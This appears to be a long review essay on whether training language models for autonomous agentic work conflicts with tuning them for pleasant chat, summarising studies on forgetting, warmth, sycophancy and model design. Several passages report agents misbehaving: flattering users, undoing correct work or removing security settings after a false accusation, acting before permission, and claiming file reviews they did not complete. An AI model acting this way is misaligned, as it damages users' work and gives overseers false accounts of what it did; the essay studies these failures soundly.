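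Other methods also bring simulated users into agentic training, as Sun and colleagues' does. *UserRL* (2025) provides eight practice environments, most of which include a simulated user. *InfoPO* (2026) trains agents to balance gathering information against getting on with the task. *EAU* (2026) develops the environment and the simulated user along with the agent. One of its tests resembles customer support, because the user has tools that the agent can't operate, and the agent has to talk the user through each step.

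Simulating several futures for every reply takes extra computing power, and a model that learns to ask may ask too many questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied 700 incomplete software tasks to find out which missing details affect success and which questions users can answer. It found that excess questions waste the user's effort and that irrelevant answers cancel out any benefit from the extra information. The paper's training method therefore rewards questions based on how useful they are likely to be and whether the user can answer them.

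*CollabLLM*'s penalty for asking a question may also be wrong for autonomous work. The penalty depends on the number of tokens, so a ten-word question adds almost nothing to it, even if the question would hold up an overnight job until morning. Developers could include waiting time in the penalty, using a simulated user who replies at once in some tasks and is away for hours in others.

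## Does training on agentic tasks weaken a model's other abilities?

The most direct test for interference is to measure a model's abilities, train it on agentic tasks and measure them again. Several research groups did this with open models in 2025 and 2026. Most of them were trying to build a better agent and ran only a few general tests at the end to check for lost abilities, so their evidence is limited.

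### Why new training can erase old skills

Neural networks tend to lose old skills while learning new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts the model only to reduce its errors on the new examples, so it can weaken skills those examples don't use.

Suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0. The old task requires *a* = 0, and the new task requires *a* + *b* = 1. Training on the new task alone raises both weights equally, because raising either one reduces the error by the same amount, and it stops when both reach 0.5. The model has learned the new task, but *a* is now wrong for the old one. If the training data also include examples of the old task, the weights settle at *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, which works for both tasks.

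Because this model can already handle the old examples, their only effect is to rule out solutions that would damage its existing abilities. A real model has billions of weights, so there is often a solution that works for both tasks. However, mixing in old examples protects only the skills those examples exercise, and no mixture can help when two uses require opposite responses to the same input.

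### Small losses after narrow training

In *Dyad*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, in simulated environments. In ALFWorld, a model does household chores through typed commands, and in WebShop it buys products that match a shopper's instructions. Ordinary GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised the larger model's score from 46 to 85 in ALFWorld and from 33 to 73 in WebShop. The researchers then tested the same models on general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), competition maths (HMMT) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

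| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, original | 69.3 | 36.3 | 47.4 |
| After ALFWorld | 68.1 | 30.3 | 46.2 |
| After WebShop | 67.9 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, original | 71.9 | 39.8 | 59.6 |
| After ALFWorld | 70.7 | 35.1 | 58.3 |
| After WebShop | 70.4 | 36.7 | 57.8 |

Every score fell, and the same happened with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also gives credit for individual steps. All 24 comparisons showed a fall, which is very unlikely to be chance, even though they share the same six original scores. Knowledge and programming scores all fell by less than two points. Maths scores fell by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but the test has only 33 problems with four attempts at each, so the largest fall amounts to about eight answers out of 132.

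Maths scores may have fallen most because the researchers switched off the models' thinking mode during training and limited each turn to 512 tokens, far fewer than a hard maths problem usually needs. Both environments had the same limit, so the results can't confirm this explanation. The scores fell even though the training included a penalty for drifting from the original model.

Training on DIVE, a set of about 1,500 tasks, also reduced the models' general ability somewhat, despite the variety of tools in the tasks. Training on CodeGym, which turns some 80,000 coding problems into chains of function calls, mostly improved their general scores, although knowledge or programming scores still fell in some settings. CodeGym resembles the maths and programming tests much more than household chores do, which may explain the gains.

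Training on a wider range of agent tasks does help with other agentic work. In *AgentRL* (2025), models trained on one agent task did poorly on others, while a model trained on five tasks nearly matched the best single-task model on each.

Dyad itself is a modified model that Zhan and colleagues designed to reduce interference. An ordinary agent writes out its choice of action as text, so the same machinery has to learn both language and control of the environment. Dyad adds a separate component that converts the description of each available action into a list of numbers, **z**. The language model's internal state is another such list, **q**, and the probability of choosing action *a* is

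e^(**z**ₐ · **q**) / the sum of e^(**z** · **q**) over all available actions

Dyad scored higher than the matching ordinary model in all 24 general comparisons, and it also performed better on the agentic tasks. After ALFWorld training with GRPO, the 9-billion-parameter version solved 91% of the chores and slightly exceeded the original model on all three general tests. Its maths score still fell after WebShop training, from 39.8 to 37.0. Dyad's better results on both kinds of task show that the ordinary models' losses were not an unavoidable result of learning the new skill.

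### Knowledge and reasoning can move in opposite directions

Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, used supervised fine-tuning instead. They converted the code of real software tools into simulated tools, then had language models play a user and an assistant working through tasks with the simulated tools. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 7,000 of the resulting conversations, and trained other copies on the same number of examples from three existing tool-use datasets.

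Most of the datasets improved the model's scores on HellaSwag, GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, which test everyday inference, school maths and science. Every dataset lowered the model's scores on CommonsenseQA and MMLU, which depend more on stored knowledge. On each of the five tests, the researchers' own data produced the largest gain or the smallest loss. They published these results only as a chart, without exact scores.

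It is hard to tell how much of this comes from agentic training. The study had no comparison copy of the model trained on 7,000 ordinary conversations, which might have caused the same loss of knowledge. The starting model had also only been pretrained, not trained to chat, so it had no chat habits to lose, and some of its gains could come from learning to answer questions in the expected form.

The same study reports a more alarming result for a model that had already been through chat training. When the researchers fine-tuned the finished Qwen3-8B on ToolACE, an existing dataset, its score on a multi-turn test of tool use fell from 37.0% to 4.0%, and its score on conversations with a missing detail fell from 23.5% to 1.5%. Fine-tuning on the new data instead gave scores of 37.0% and 24.5%.

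ToolACE conversations average 1.2 turns, compared with 4.0 in the new data. Shi and colleagues suspect that noise or a poor structural fit in the older datasets disrupted the model's existing abilities. Training on single exchanges could plausibly weaken a model's handling of longer conversations. Both the old and new data were about tools, so knowing that training was "agentic" is not enough to predict the result.

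### How much does general data help?

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) mixed general data into agentic training from the start in *From Final Artifacts to Trajectories*. In their method, RetroGen, a model starts from a finished expert document, such as a legal judgment, and reconstructs the searches and notes that could have led to it. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on about 50 million tokens each. Reconstructed research sessions made up 80% of the training data, and the other 20% was general data, including instructions, conversations, long-form writing, maths and code.

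They tested each model before and after training on school maths, general knowledge, programming and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions that software can verify, such as a word limit. They found no systematic loss, and most scores stayed level or rose slightly. This is encouraging and consistent with the idea that mixing in general data prevents forgetting, but every training run included that data, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. The general data also gave the models practice in three of the four tested skills.

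A comparison in the same study shows that making a fifth of the training data general does not guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities, because the rest of the data also matters a great deal. The researchers kept the general data but replaced the research sessions with WebCPM, an older dataset of questions answered from web pages. On ALCE, a test of answers with citations, all four models then scored 11 to 37 points lower than before training. Qwen3-8B fell from 83.3 to 46.7, while the RetroGen version rose to 88.0.

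Tencent's *Youtu-LLM* (2025) used far more agentic data, and used it earlier in training. Tencent pretrained the model, which has only 2 billion parameters, on general text and then on more science and code. Before fine-tuning, the model went through a "mid-training" stage of 340 billion tokens, about 60% of them from records of agentic work. For comparison, Tencent gave the same fine-tuning to a copy that had skipped this stage. The agentic stage raised the share of real software problems solved on SWE-bench Verified from 12.4% to 17.7%, and the score on τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service, from 12.5 to 15.0. The score on BFCL, a test of function calls, fell slightly, from 59.3 to 58.0.

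That comparison covers only agent tests, so it doesn't show whether the stage weakened anything else. The finished model did well on general tests for its size, scoring 61.6 on MMLU-Pro, for example, compared with 54.9 for Qwen3-1.7B. A small model can evidently combine heavy agentic training with good general scores, though this one might have scored higher without the agentic stage.

Smaller trials by the Tencent team suggest that the proportion of agentic data matters. The team mixed 3.3 billion tokens of agentic maths work with 40 billion general tokens, then repeated the maths portion up to five times, which raised its share from about 8% to 29%. Scores improved up to three repetitions. At five, the model planned slightly better but became worse at calculating and at checking solutions. The team suspects that the narrow data had begun to overwhelm general knowledge. When the team repeated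 records of tool use, each repetition lowered the model's scores on programming and tool selection, so too much agentic data can harm even agentic skills.

Developers can also choose which words the model learns to predict. When Tencent trained the model on records of web research, including the search results, its planning score fell from 35.7% to 33.7%. When the model no longer had to predict the search results, the score recovered to 35.2%. Part of the drop had come from training the model to imitate web pages, which it would never need to write.

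### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

*RL's Razor* (2025) found that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning when both methods teach the new task equally well. This is probably because reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts and so tends to find a solution close to what the model already does, while supervised fine-tuning trains the model on text that may be very unlike its own.

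The experiments here can't confirm that ranking, because they differ in models, tasks and tests. Zhan and colleagues' results show that reinforcement learning can still weaken a model's other abilities, at least when the environment is narrow.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers a more precise account of what reinforcement learning changes. Beam is an open model from the company Reflection AI, with 501 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion at a time. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share *π* of the model's attempts, and those attempts earn rewards that are *g* standard deviations higher than the others. In each unit of training, the logarithm of the behaviour's odds changes by approximately

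2 · *k* · *g* · *π* · (1 − *π*)

where *k* is a constant for the training recipe. If *g* is positive the behaviour spreads, and if *g* is negative it dies out. If *g* is near zero, the behaviour stays as common as it was after supervised fine-tuning. Starting frequency matters too. The term *π*(1 − *π*) is 0.25 for a habit in half of all attempts but only about 0.01 for a habit in one attempt in a hundred, so the common habit changes 25 times as fast.

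Reflection estimated *k* from one training run. Given measurements from the very start of training, the equation then predicted whether bad habits would grow or shrink under different rewards. The company used such forecasts to suppress needless formatting and templated replies.

The equation fits the idea that agentic training shifts a model's style only towards whatever style its successful attempts happened to have. But Reflection tested the equation while training for safety and conversation. The equation describes behaviour on the training tasks and doesn't predict which habits will carry over from code to chat.

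### Following instructions while reasoning

Training a model to reason can make it worse at following simple instructions. The 2025 benchmark MathIF gives models maths problems along with constraints on the answer, such as its language or length. Models that were better at reasoning often followed these constraints less well. This matters in chat, where a model that gives a page of correct working has still failed a user who asked for two sentences.

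Tencent's tests show how poorly some reasoning models follow instructions. Two small models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning scored only 29.4% and 34.6% on IFEval. Qwen3-4B, which also reasons before it answers, scored 83.6%, and Youtu-LLM scored 81.2% after its agentic training. These models differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but the high scores show that a model can have reasoning and agentic skills and still follow explicit instructions.

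Developers can also train instruction following directly. Reflection added rules about length, format or vocabulary to ordinary user requests, and rewarded a reply only if software confirmed that it obeyed the rule and a judge agreed that it addressed the request. With the software check alone, the model learned to obey the rule without addressing the request. Beam's performance on IFBench, another test of instruction following, improved by 24.7% during reinforcement learning.

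Reflection combined separately trained specialist models for agentic work and conversation into one model, but the result was still somewhat rigid. The company embedded hard reasoning problems in conversational prompts to test whether the model could handle the reasoning and the conversation together. It still reasoned well, but it sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues to behave conversationally. Reflection concluded that some features of the agentic training were deeply ingrained. A user who asks a technical question in chat could therefore get an answer formatted for an automatic checker.

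### What carries over into conversation

The clearest example of agentic training changing how a model converses also comes from Reflection. The company trained its conversation specialist partly on tool-use tasks with a simulated user, such as a customer who left out some details at first. Some of these tasks explicitly required the model to ask for the missing details. Afterwards, the model also asked needless follow-up questions in other conversations.

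Reflection fixed this by adding two graders to the reward for helpful conversation. One penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and the other penalised withholding content, such as by asking for clarification when the model could have answered. The penalties multiplied the existing reward, so a reply worth 0.8 with a penalty factor of 0.5 would earn 0.4. Needless questions became less common, although the company doesn't report the rates before or after. Researchers have proposed simulated users as a way to fix models that never ask questions, but training with them can therefore make models ask too many unless some of the training also rewards direct answers.

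*Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) studies training in which a model attempts a task and learns from how a teacher model would have continued its attempts. After one form of this training, models wrote what looked like a request to the user and called a tool in the same step, sometimes before they had the information or permission that the call required. In a chat, this would be like asking "Shall I cancel the booking?" while cancelling it. Training on customer-service tasks reduced this failure to wait. The paper cautions that the patterns it counted in the models' text may not be real questions to a user.

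Training without a user doesn't necessarily make a model worse at serving one. Zhan and colleagues trained models in DIVE and CodeGym, two environments that aren't built around conversation, and tested them on τ²-bench, where the agent has to talk to a simulated customer as well as operate tools. Across three model sizes, two environments and two training formulas, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score nine times and lowered it three times, by no more than one point each. But the agent had instructions to ask for missing information, so the result is little evidence of how readily it would ask unprompted.

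Even this test measures whether a model solves a customer's problem, and the other general tests are further still from everyday chat. They cover knowledge, maths, programming and compliance with format rules, mostly in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A model can do well on multiple-choice tests and still answer everyday questions in prose that is unpleasant to read. None of the four main before-and-after studies measured whether people preferred the model's ordinary replies from before or after its agentic training.

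Reflection has come closest to measuring how agentic training affects conversation. It used people's ratings to build an automatic judge of conversation that covers nine qualities, including clarity, focus and tone. The judge compares a model's replies to 455 open-ended prompts with those of six other models. It predicted that Beam would beat a rival model, GLM-5.2, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%. The conversation specialist's scores rose throughout its final training run, which included both tool-use tasks and rewards for good conversation. This is some evidence that the two kinds of training can coexist, but the conversation rewards probably drove the rise. The same judge could score two copies of a chat model, one after agentic training and one after an equal amount of ordinary training, to show how much of any change in conversation came from the agentic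 tasks.

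## Does tuning for pleasant conversation harm autonomous work?

Tuning a model for chat could also make it worse at autonomous work. Someone chatting wants a quick, short and friendly reply, while a long task may need slow thinking, plenty of working notes and a blunt report of what went wrong.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful, erratic and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

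| Change | Introduced | Undone | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable, so Anthropic changed the default from high to medium. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the old default after customers said they would rather start with the more capable setting and turn it down for simple tasks.

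The second change was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper and faster. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the older reasoning text a single time, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn. Claude therefore kept editing files with less and less record of why it had chosen those edits. The bug did not improve conversation, and a model that loses its own reasoning would do worse in a long chat too.

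The third change was aimed at Opus 4.7, which Anthropic describes as wordy in a way that helps on hard problems. A new line in the system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had found no loss in several weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, it ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't explain the mechanism. One possibility is that the model rereads what it wrote between tool calls at every later step, so limiting that text removes some of its working.

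Only the first and third changes bear on the trade-off. Anthropic made both partly for users, who have to wait for the model and read its output, and both made the work worse. But all three changes were to the software around the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model weights were unaffected, and Willison likewise blamed the harness. The episode is therefore a case of conflicting ideals and can't show interference from training. Anthropic also used training to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, which could have caused interference, but it doesn't report whether this made the model worse in other ways.

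### Models trained to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 to GPT-4o, and compared each with its original.

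The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points.

The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth.

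Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning on these conversations didn't by itself cause the losses. A system prompt asking for warmth had effects similar to those of warmth training, but smaller and less consistent.

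The most relevant result for autonomous work may be that the warm models kept their scores on school maths and general knowledge, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on knowledge. This suggests that warmth mainly affected how readily the models contradicted people, not their underlying ability. A warm agent that gets its feedback from a test suite might therefore perform almost as well, unless a person tells it something false.

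### Was warmth the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the damage comes from the fine-tuning data, not the tone. They rebuilt the set of conversations at about ten times the size and trained three models of around 8 billion parameters on it, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. Two of their tests are close to what an agent needs. One tests writing short programs, and the other checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives without pressure.

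| Test (score out of 100) | Model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Llama-3.1-8B | 43 | 44 | 47 |
| Programming | Qwen3-8B | 76 | 63 | 63 |
| Programming | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 63 | 61 | 66 |
| Honesty | Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 34 | 42 |
| Honesty | Qwen3-8B | 31 | 63 | 65 |
| Honesty | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68 | 42 | 57 |

Warm replies never did worse than the original ones on either programming test, but with them two of the models lost an extra four points on trivia. If warmth harmed programming, the programming tests should have shown it, though they involve short functions rather than long tasks.

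This doesn't overturn the earlier study, because results from the cold models had already shown that the same conversations could be harmless. Shi and colleagues don't discuss that control in their main text. Both results could be right. Shi and colleagues used smaller models and far more data. The original replies also came from an early ChatGPT, so training on them may have lowered newer models' performance towards that of an older one. The cold style may also have improved accuracy, masking some damage from the fine-tuning.

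Shi and colleagues' other results give some support to the worry about warmth, though the problem seems to be warmth about everything more than warmth itself. Using two datasets, they also trained models to vary their tone, for example by being direct about maths and warm about distress. These models scored 3 to 29 points higher for honesty than models that were always warm. The honesty test has only 125 questions, so the small gaps mean little, but the models with a varied tone scored higher in all six comparisons.

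### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case of a commercial chatbot becoming too agreeable is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

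OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training behind an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines many reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

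Training can push a model towards flattery without anyone rewarding flattery on purpose. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest reply gets 0.8 from the main reward signal and a flattering one gets 0.5, while their scores from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards it, even though the main signal's scores haven't changed.

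OpenAI's checks before release mostly missed the problem. The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover maths and coding as well as chat, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

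OpenAI set the rewards itself, so its account is strong evidence that rewarding what users like can distort a model's judgement. But OpenAI describes damage to conversations and reports no loss in coding, which makes the account weak evidence of harm to autonomous work.

### What would an agreeable agent do?

Suppose the agent has fixed the shop's refunds. The next morning, customers aren't getting their receipts because the email provider is down, but the owner tells the agent that its fix is to blame. A chatbot that agreed would give one wrong answer, but an agent that agreed might undo the fix, and customers would again get the wrong refunds.

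Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with 365 tasks in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. In each scored run, the agent's work was correct before a message or file falsely blamed it for a later problem. The agent could find evidence supporting the work but could not get the facts that would settle the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information.

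All 14 models sometimes damaged correct work when running in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%. The stronger models often stated a reason not to make a damaging change before making it. In more than half of the runs in which Opus 5 did damage, it had first cited the evidence that the work was correct. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol stated that removing a security certificate's settings would take a website's encrypted service offline, and then removed them.

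Either chat training or agentic training could lead a model to undo verified work when it is accused of a mistake. Chat training may teach it to accept the blame to please people, and agentic training may teach it to finish every job without asking, so that it treats the accusation as another bug to fix. Mao and colleagues compared finished models, so they can't tell which kind of training caused the damage. The harness also matters, since Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27% of runs in Claude Code and 43% in OpenCode. A written rule telling two models to demand new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work cut the share of runs with damage from 42% to 13%.

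Agents also have to report their own failures when nobody has accused them of anything. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files that fitted easily within each model's context window. In 68% of runs, the agent didn't look at every file, even though reading a single line of a file counted as looking at it. In four out of five of those incomplete runs, the final report misleadingly claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

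Smyth and colleagues distinguish this fault from sycophancy because the user expressed no opinion for the model to echo. They cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what a grader seems to reward, and sometimes less honest as a result. On this account, agents oversell their work because they were trained for autonomous work, and making them less agreeable in chat wouldn't fix the problem.

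*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), a smaller study, measured both faults in the same coding agents. Most of the 14 set-ups never passed off a shortcut as finished work in 12 attempts, and the worst did so twice. They differed far more in how often they silently went along with a user who insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did so in six replies, while Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so every time. The exact rates are uncertain with so few attempts, but an agent can evidently be honest about its own work and still defer to a user who is wrong.

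Long sessions may make deference worse. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in conversation and found that 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply. A system prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model, but seven then failed more often by being cold or paternalistic. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, reports that six older models became 6.3 points less accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews after a user contradicted them. That figure is doubtful because the paper's counts of changed answers imply a fall of about 13 points. Despite the paper's title, the models had no tools and no task to carry out.

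Agreeableness doesn't always affect the work. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) told teams of agents to be very kind, cooperative and trusting, and found no significant change in how much of a coding or research task they completed. But when GPT-4o agents were bargaining, the same instruction raised the share who struck a deal from 37% to 71%. These were older models that were prompted, not trained, to be agreeable, and no one in the coding teams was deliberately making false claims.

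### Is this stronger than the evidence for harm to chat?

The evidence of harm is fairly strong for settings and prompts. Anthropic kept the model fixed, removed an instruction and measured the difference. This is a cleaner test than any comparison between releases of ChatGPT or Claude. But the instruction caused a 3% drop on one evaluation, and removing it reversed the drop.

Good experiments have trained models for agentic work or for conversation, but they didn't test how the training affected the other use. Zhan and colleagues gave models agentic training and found small losses on exams, but didn't test everyday conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models as big as GPT-4o to be warmer and found larger losses, but tested them on questions rather than long tasks. The warmth study is the better evidence that tuning a model's manner can change its judgement, but it isn't better evidence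 about autonomous work, where programming scores from Shi and colleagues suggest that the loss could be small.

Researchers could connect the two lines of research by training copies of one model on warm, cold and untouched versions of the same conversations, then testing each copy with the false accusations and file reviews. If the warm copy undid more correct work than the other two, tuning for conversation would be the cause. If all three did equally badly, and no worse than the original model, the cause would be an earlier stage of training, quite possibly the agentic one.

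## Can one model serve both uses?

Developers had to decide what to sell without waiting for that experiment. They have tried separate models for the two uses, software that picks a model for each message, single models that combine several specialists, and settings that let customers adjust one model.

### OpenAI's separate coding models

OpenAI has twice introduced a separate coding model and later dropped it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*, the company shut down its original Codex model in 2023 in favour of general-purpose ones. It revived the name in May 2025 with a coding model based on its reasoning model o3. GPT-5-Codex followed in September. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes it as a version of GPT-5 further trained on real software engineering, and recommends it only for agentic coding.

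On requests from OpenAI's own staff, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5 for the lightest tenth of turns, and spent twice as long reasoning, editing and testing for the heaviest tenth. So training for agentic coding doesn't have to make a model slow on small requests, at least when they are about code.

The coding model is less flexible in other ways. OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025) warns that the model is "not a drop-in replacement" for GPT-5. It has no setting for answer length, and it doesn't write an opening message before it starts work. If a developer asks for one, the model will probably stop before the job is done. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but perhaps in training the model wrote to the user only when it had finished, and so learned to treat any message as the end.

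OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) presents the last separate coding model, which already combined its predecessor's coding skill with GPT-5.2's general knowledge. A month later, GPT-5.4 replaced both the coding and general lines. *Introducing GPT-5.4* gives a practical reason: "to simplify the choice between models" for people who use Codex.

| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
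| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) | 56.8% | 57.7% |
| Work in a command line (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| Operating a computer through the screen (OSWorld-Verified) | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| Finding obscure facts online (BrowseComp) | 77.3% | 82.7% |
| Professional tasks (GDPval) | 70.9% | 83.0% |

The merged model scored two points lower on command-line work and higher on everything else in the table. But it was also newer and had other improvements, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the merger. They also don't measure conversation.

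Training a separate model for each use is the surest way to prevent interference, because training one model on code can't change the other. Each model can also have the defaults that suit its use. But developers then have to train and test a second model, which makes the allocation problem worse.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a separate coding model protects chat quality only if other agentic work moves to that model too. OpenAI still had a separate Codex line when it released GPT-5.2, but it had also built GPT-5.2 for agentic work, and Altman apologised for the model's prose.

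### Why Qwen split its combined model

Alibaba's Qwen team started with a combined model and then divided it. Qwen3, released in April 2025, let users choose whether it would think before answering or answer directly. In July the team replaced the largest version with two models, called Thinking and Instruct. The team said it would train them separately "so we can get the best quality possible", as quoted by Nebius (2025), a company that hosts the models.

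*From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, an essay from inside the Qwen team, describes the difficulty of combining a direct mode and a thinking mode in one model. Customers wanted the direct mode to be brief, fast, cheap and strict about format, and the thinking mode to use more tokens on hard problems and explore several approaches. Unless the team chose the combined training data very carefully, the result was "mediocre in both directions", with bloated, indecisive thinking and direct answers that were less crisp and more expensive.

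In principle, a switch should prevent this, because the input always indicates the mode and the model can learn opposite habits for the two. The modes still made each other worse, which suggests interference or poor data. The essay considers poor data the deeper problem. In practice, the switch did not fully separate the modes. With thinking turned off, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 still used words typical of reasoning, such as "wait" and "hmm", in its visible replies.

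The newsletter Interconnects concluded that the convenience of running a single model did not justify the difficulty of training a combined one. It also noted the new Instruct model's impressive scores, but the team had revised its training data too, so the split may not be the only reason for them.

Qwen's decision is only indirect evidence about chat and autonomous work. Both new models could use tools, and the customers who wanted direct answers were often businesses labeling data or rewriting text in bulk, not people having a conversation. Other developers reached the opposite conclusion in the same year and combined the two modes in one model. The essay lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as examples, and describes the ideal as a single model that can choose its own level of effort from a smooth range.

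### Software that chooses for the user

A company can keep several models and choose between them automatically. GPT-5 launched with a router, software that sent each message to either a fast model or a thinking one. The router failed for part of launch day. Routing is difficult even when the software works, because it must estimate how much thinking a question needs before any model has tried to answer it. "Can my grandmother eat grapefruit?" looks as simple as the question about frozen rice, but the answer depends on her medicines.

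By March 2026, ChatGPT's fast and thinking models had separate version numbers. heise online's *GPT-5.4* describes GPT-5.3 Instant as OpenAI's response to users who found GPT-5.2 too wordy, and says GPT-5.4 arrived barely two days later. OpenAI told users to expect the Instant and Thinking models "to evolve at different speeds". It had merged coding into the thinking model but kept a separate fast model, whose tone it could correct without changing its agents. This helps with allocation because everyday chat gets its own releases, but it doesn't help people who want to chat with the thinking model.

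The big companies now separate chat from longer work mostly through the software around the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in both ChatGPT and Codex, and Anthropic offers the same Claude models in its chat app and in Claude Code. Each company's two products differ in their tools and system prompts, and often in their default effort setting.

DeepSeek has built some of this switching into the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek's chatbot decides whether to search the web. Chatbots usually leave such decisions to a second, smaller model, which has to process the whole conversation again. DeepSeek instead adds a special marker after the user's message, and the main model outputs the decision, reusing the computation it has already done on the conversation. The same method produces search queries and conversation titles.

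DeepSeek-V4 also treats old reasoning differently in the two uses. If tools are present, the software keeps all of the model's reasoning for the whole session, so the model doesn't have to work out its plan again after each user message. In ordinary conversation, it discards earlier reasoning whenever the user writes again, because DeepSeek found little benefit in keeping it. Discarding it might also stop private shorthand from building up and appearing in chat replies, although DeepSeek doesn't claim this.

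Rules like these work well for conflicting ideals, because each use gets the treatment that suits it, but they can't repair interference. If agentic training has made a model's prose dense, it will be dense however the software routes the message.

### How developers combine specialists

Many recent open models were built using distillation. The developer trains copies of one model, called teachers, on different skills, then trains a single model, called the student, to imitate them all.

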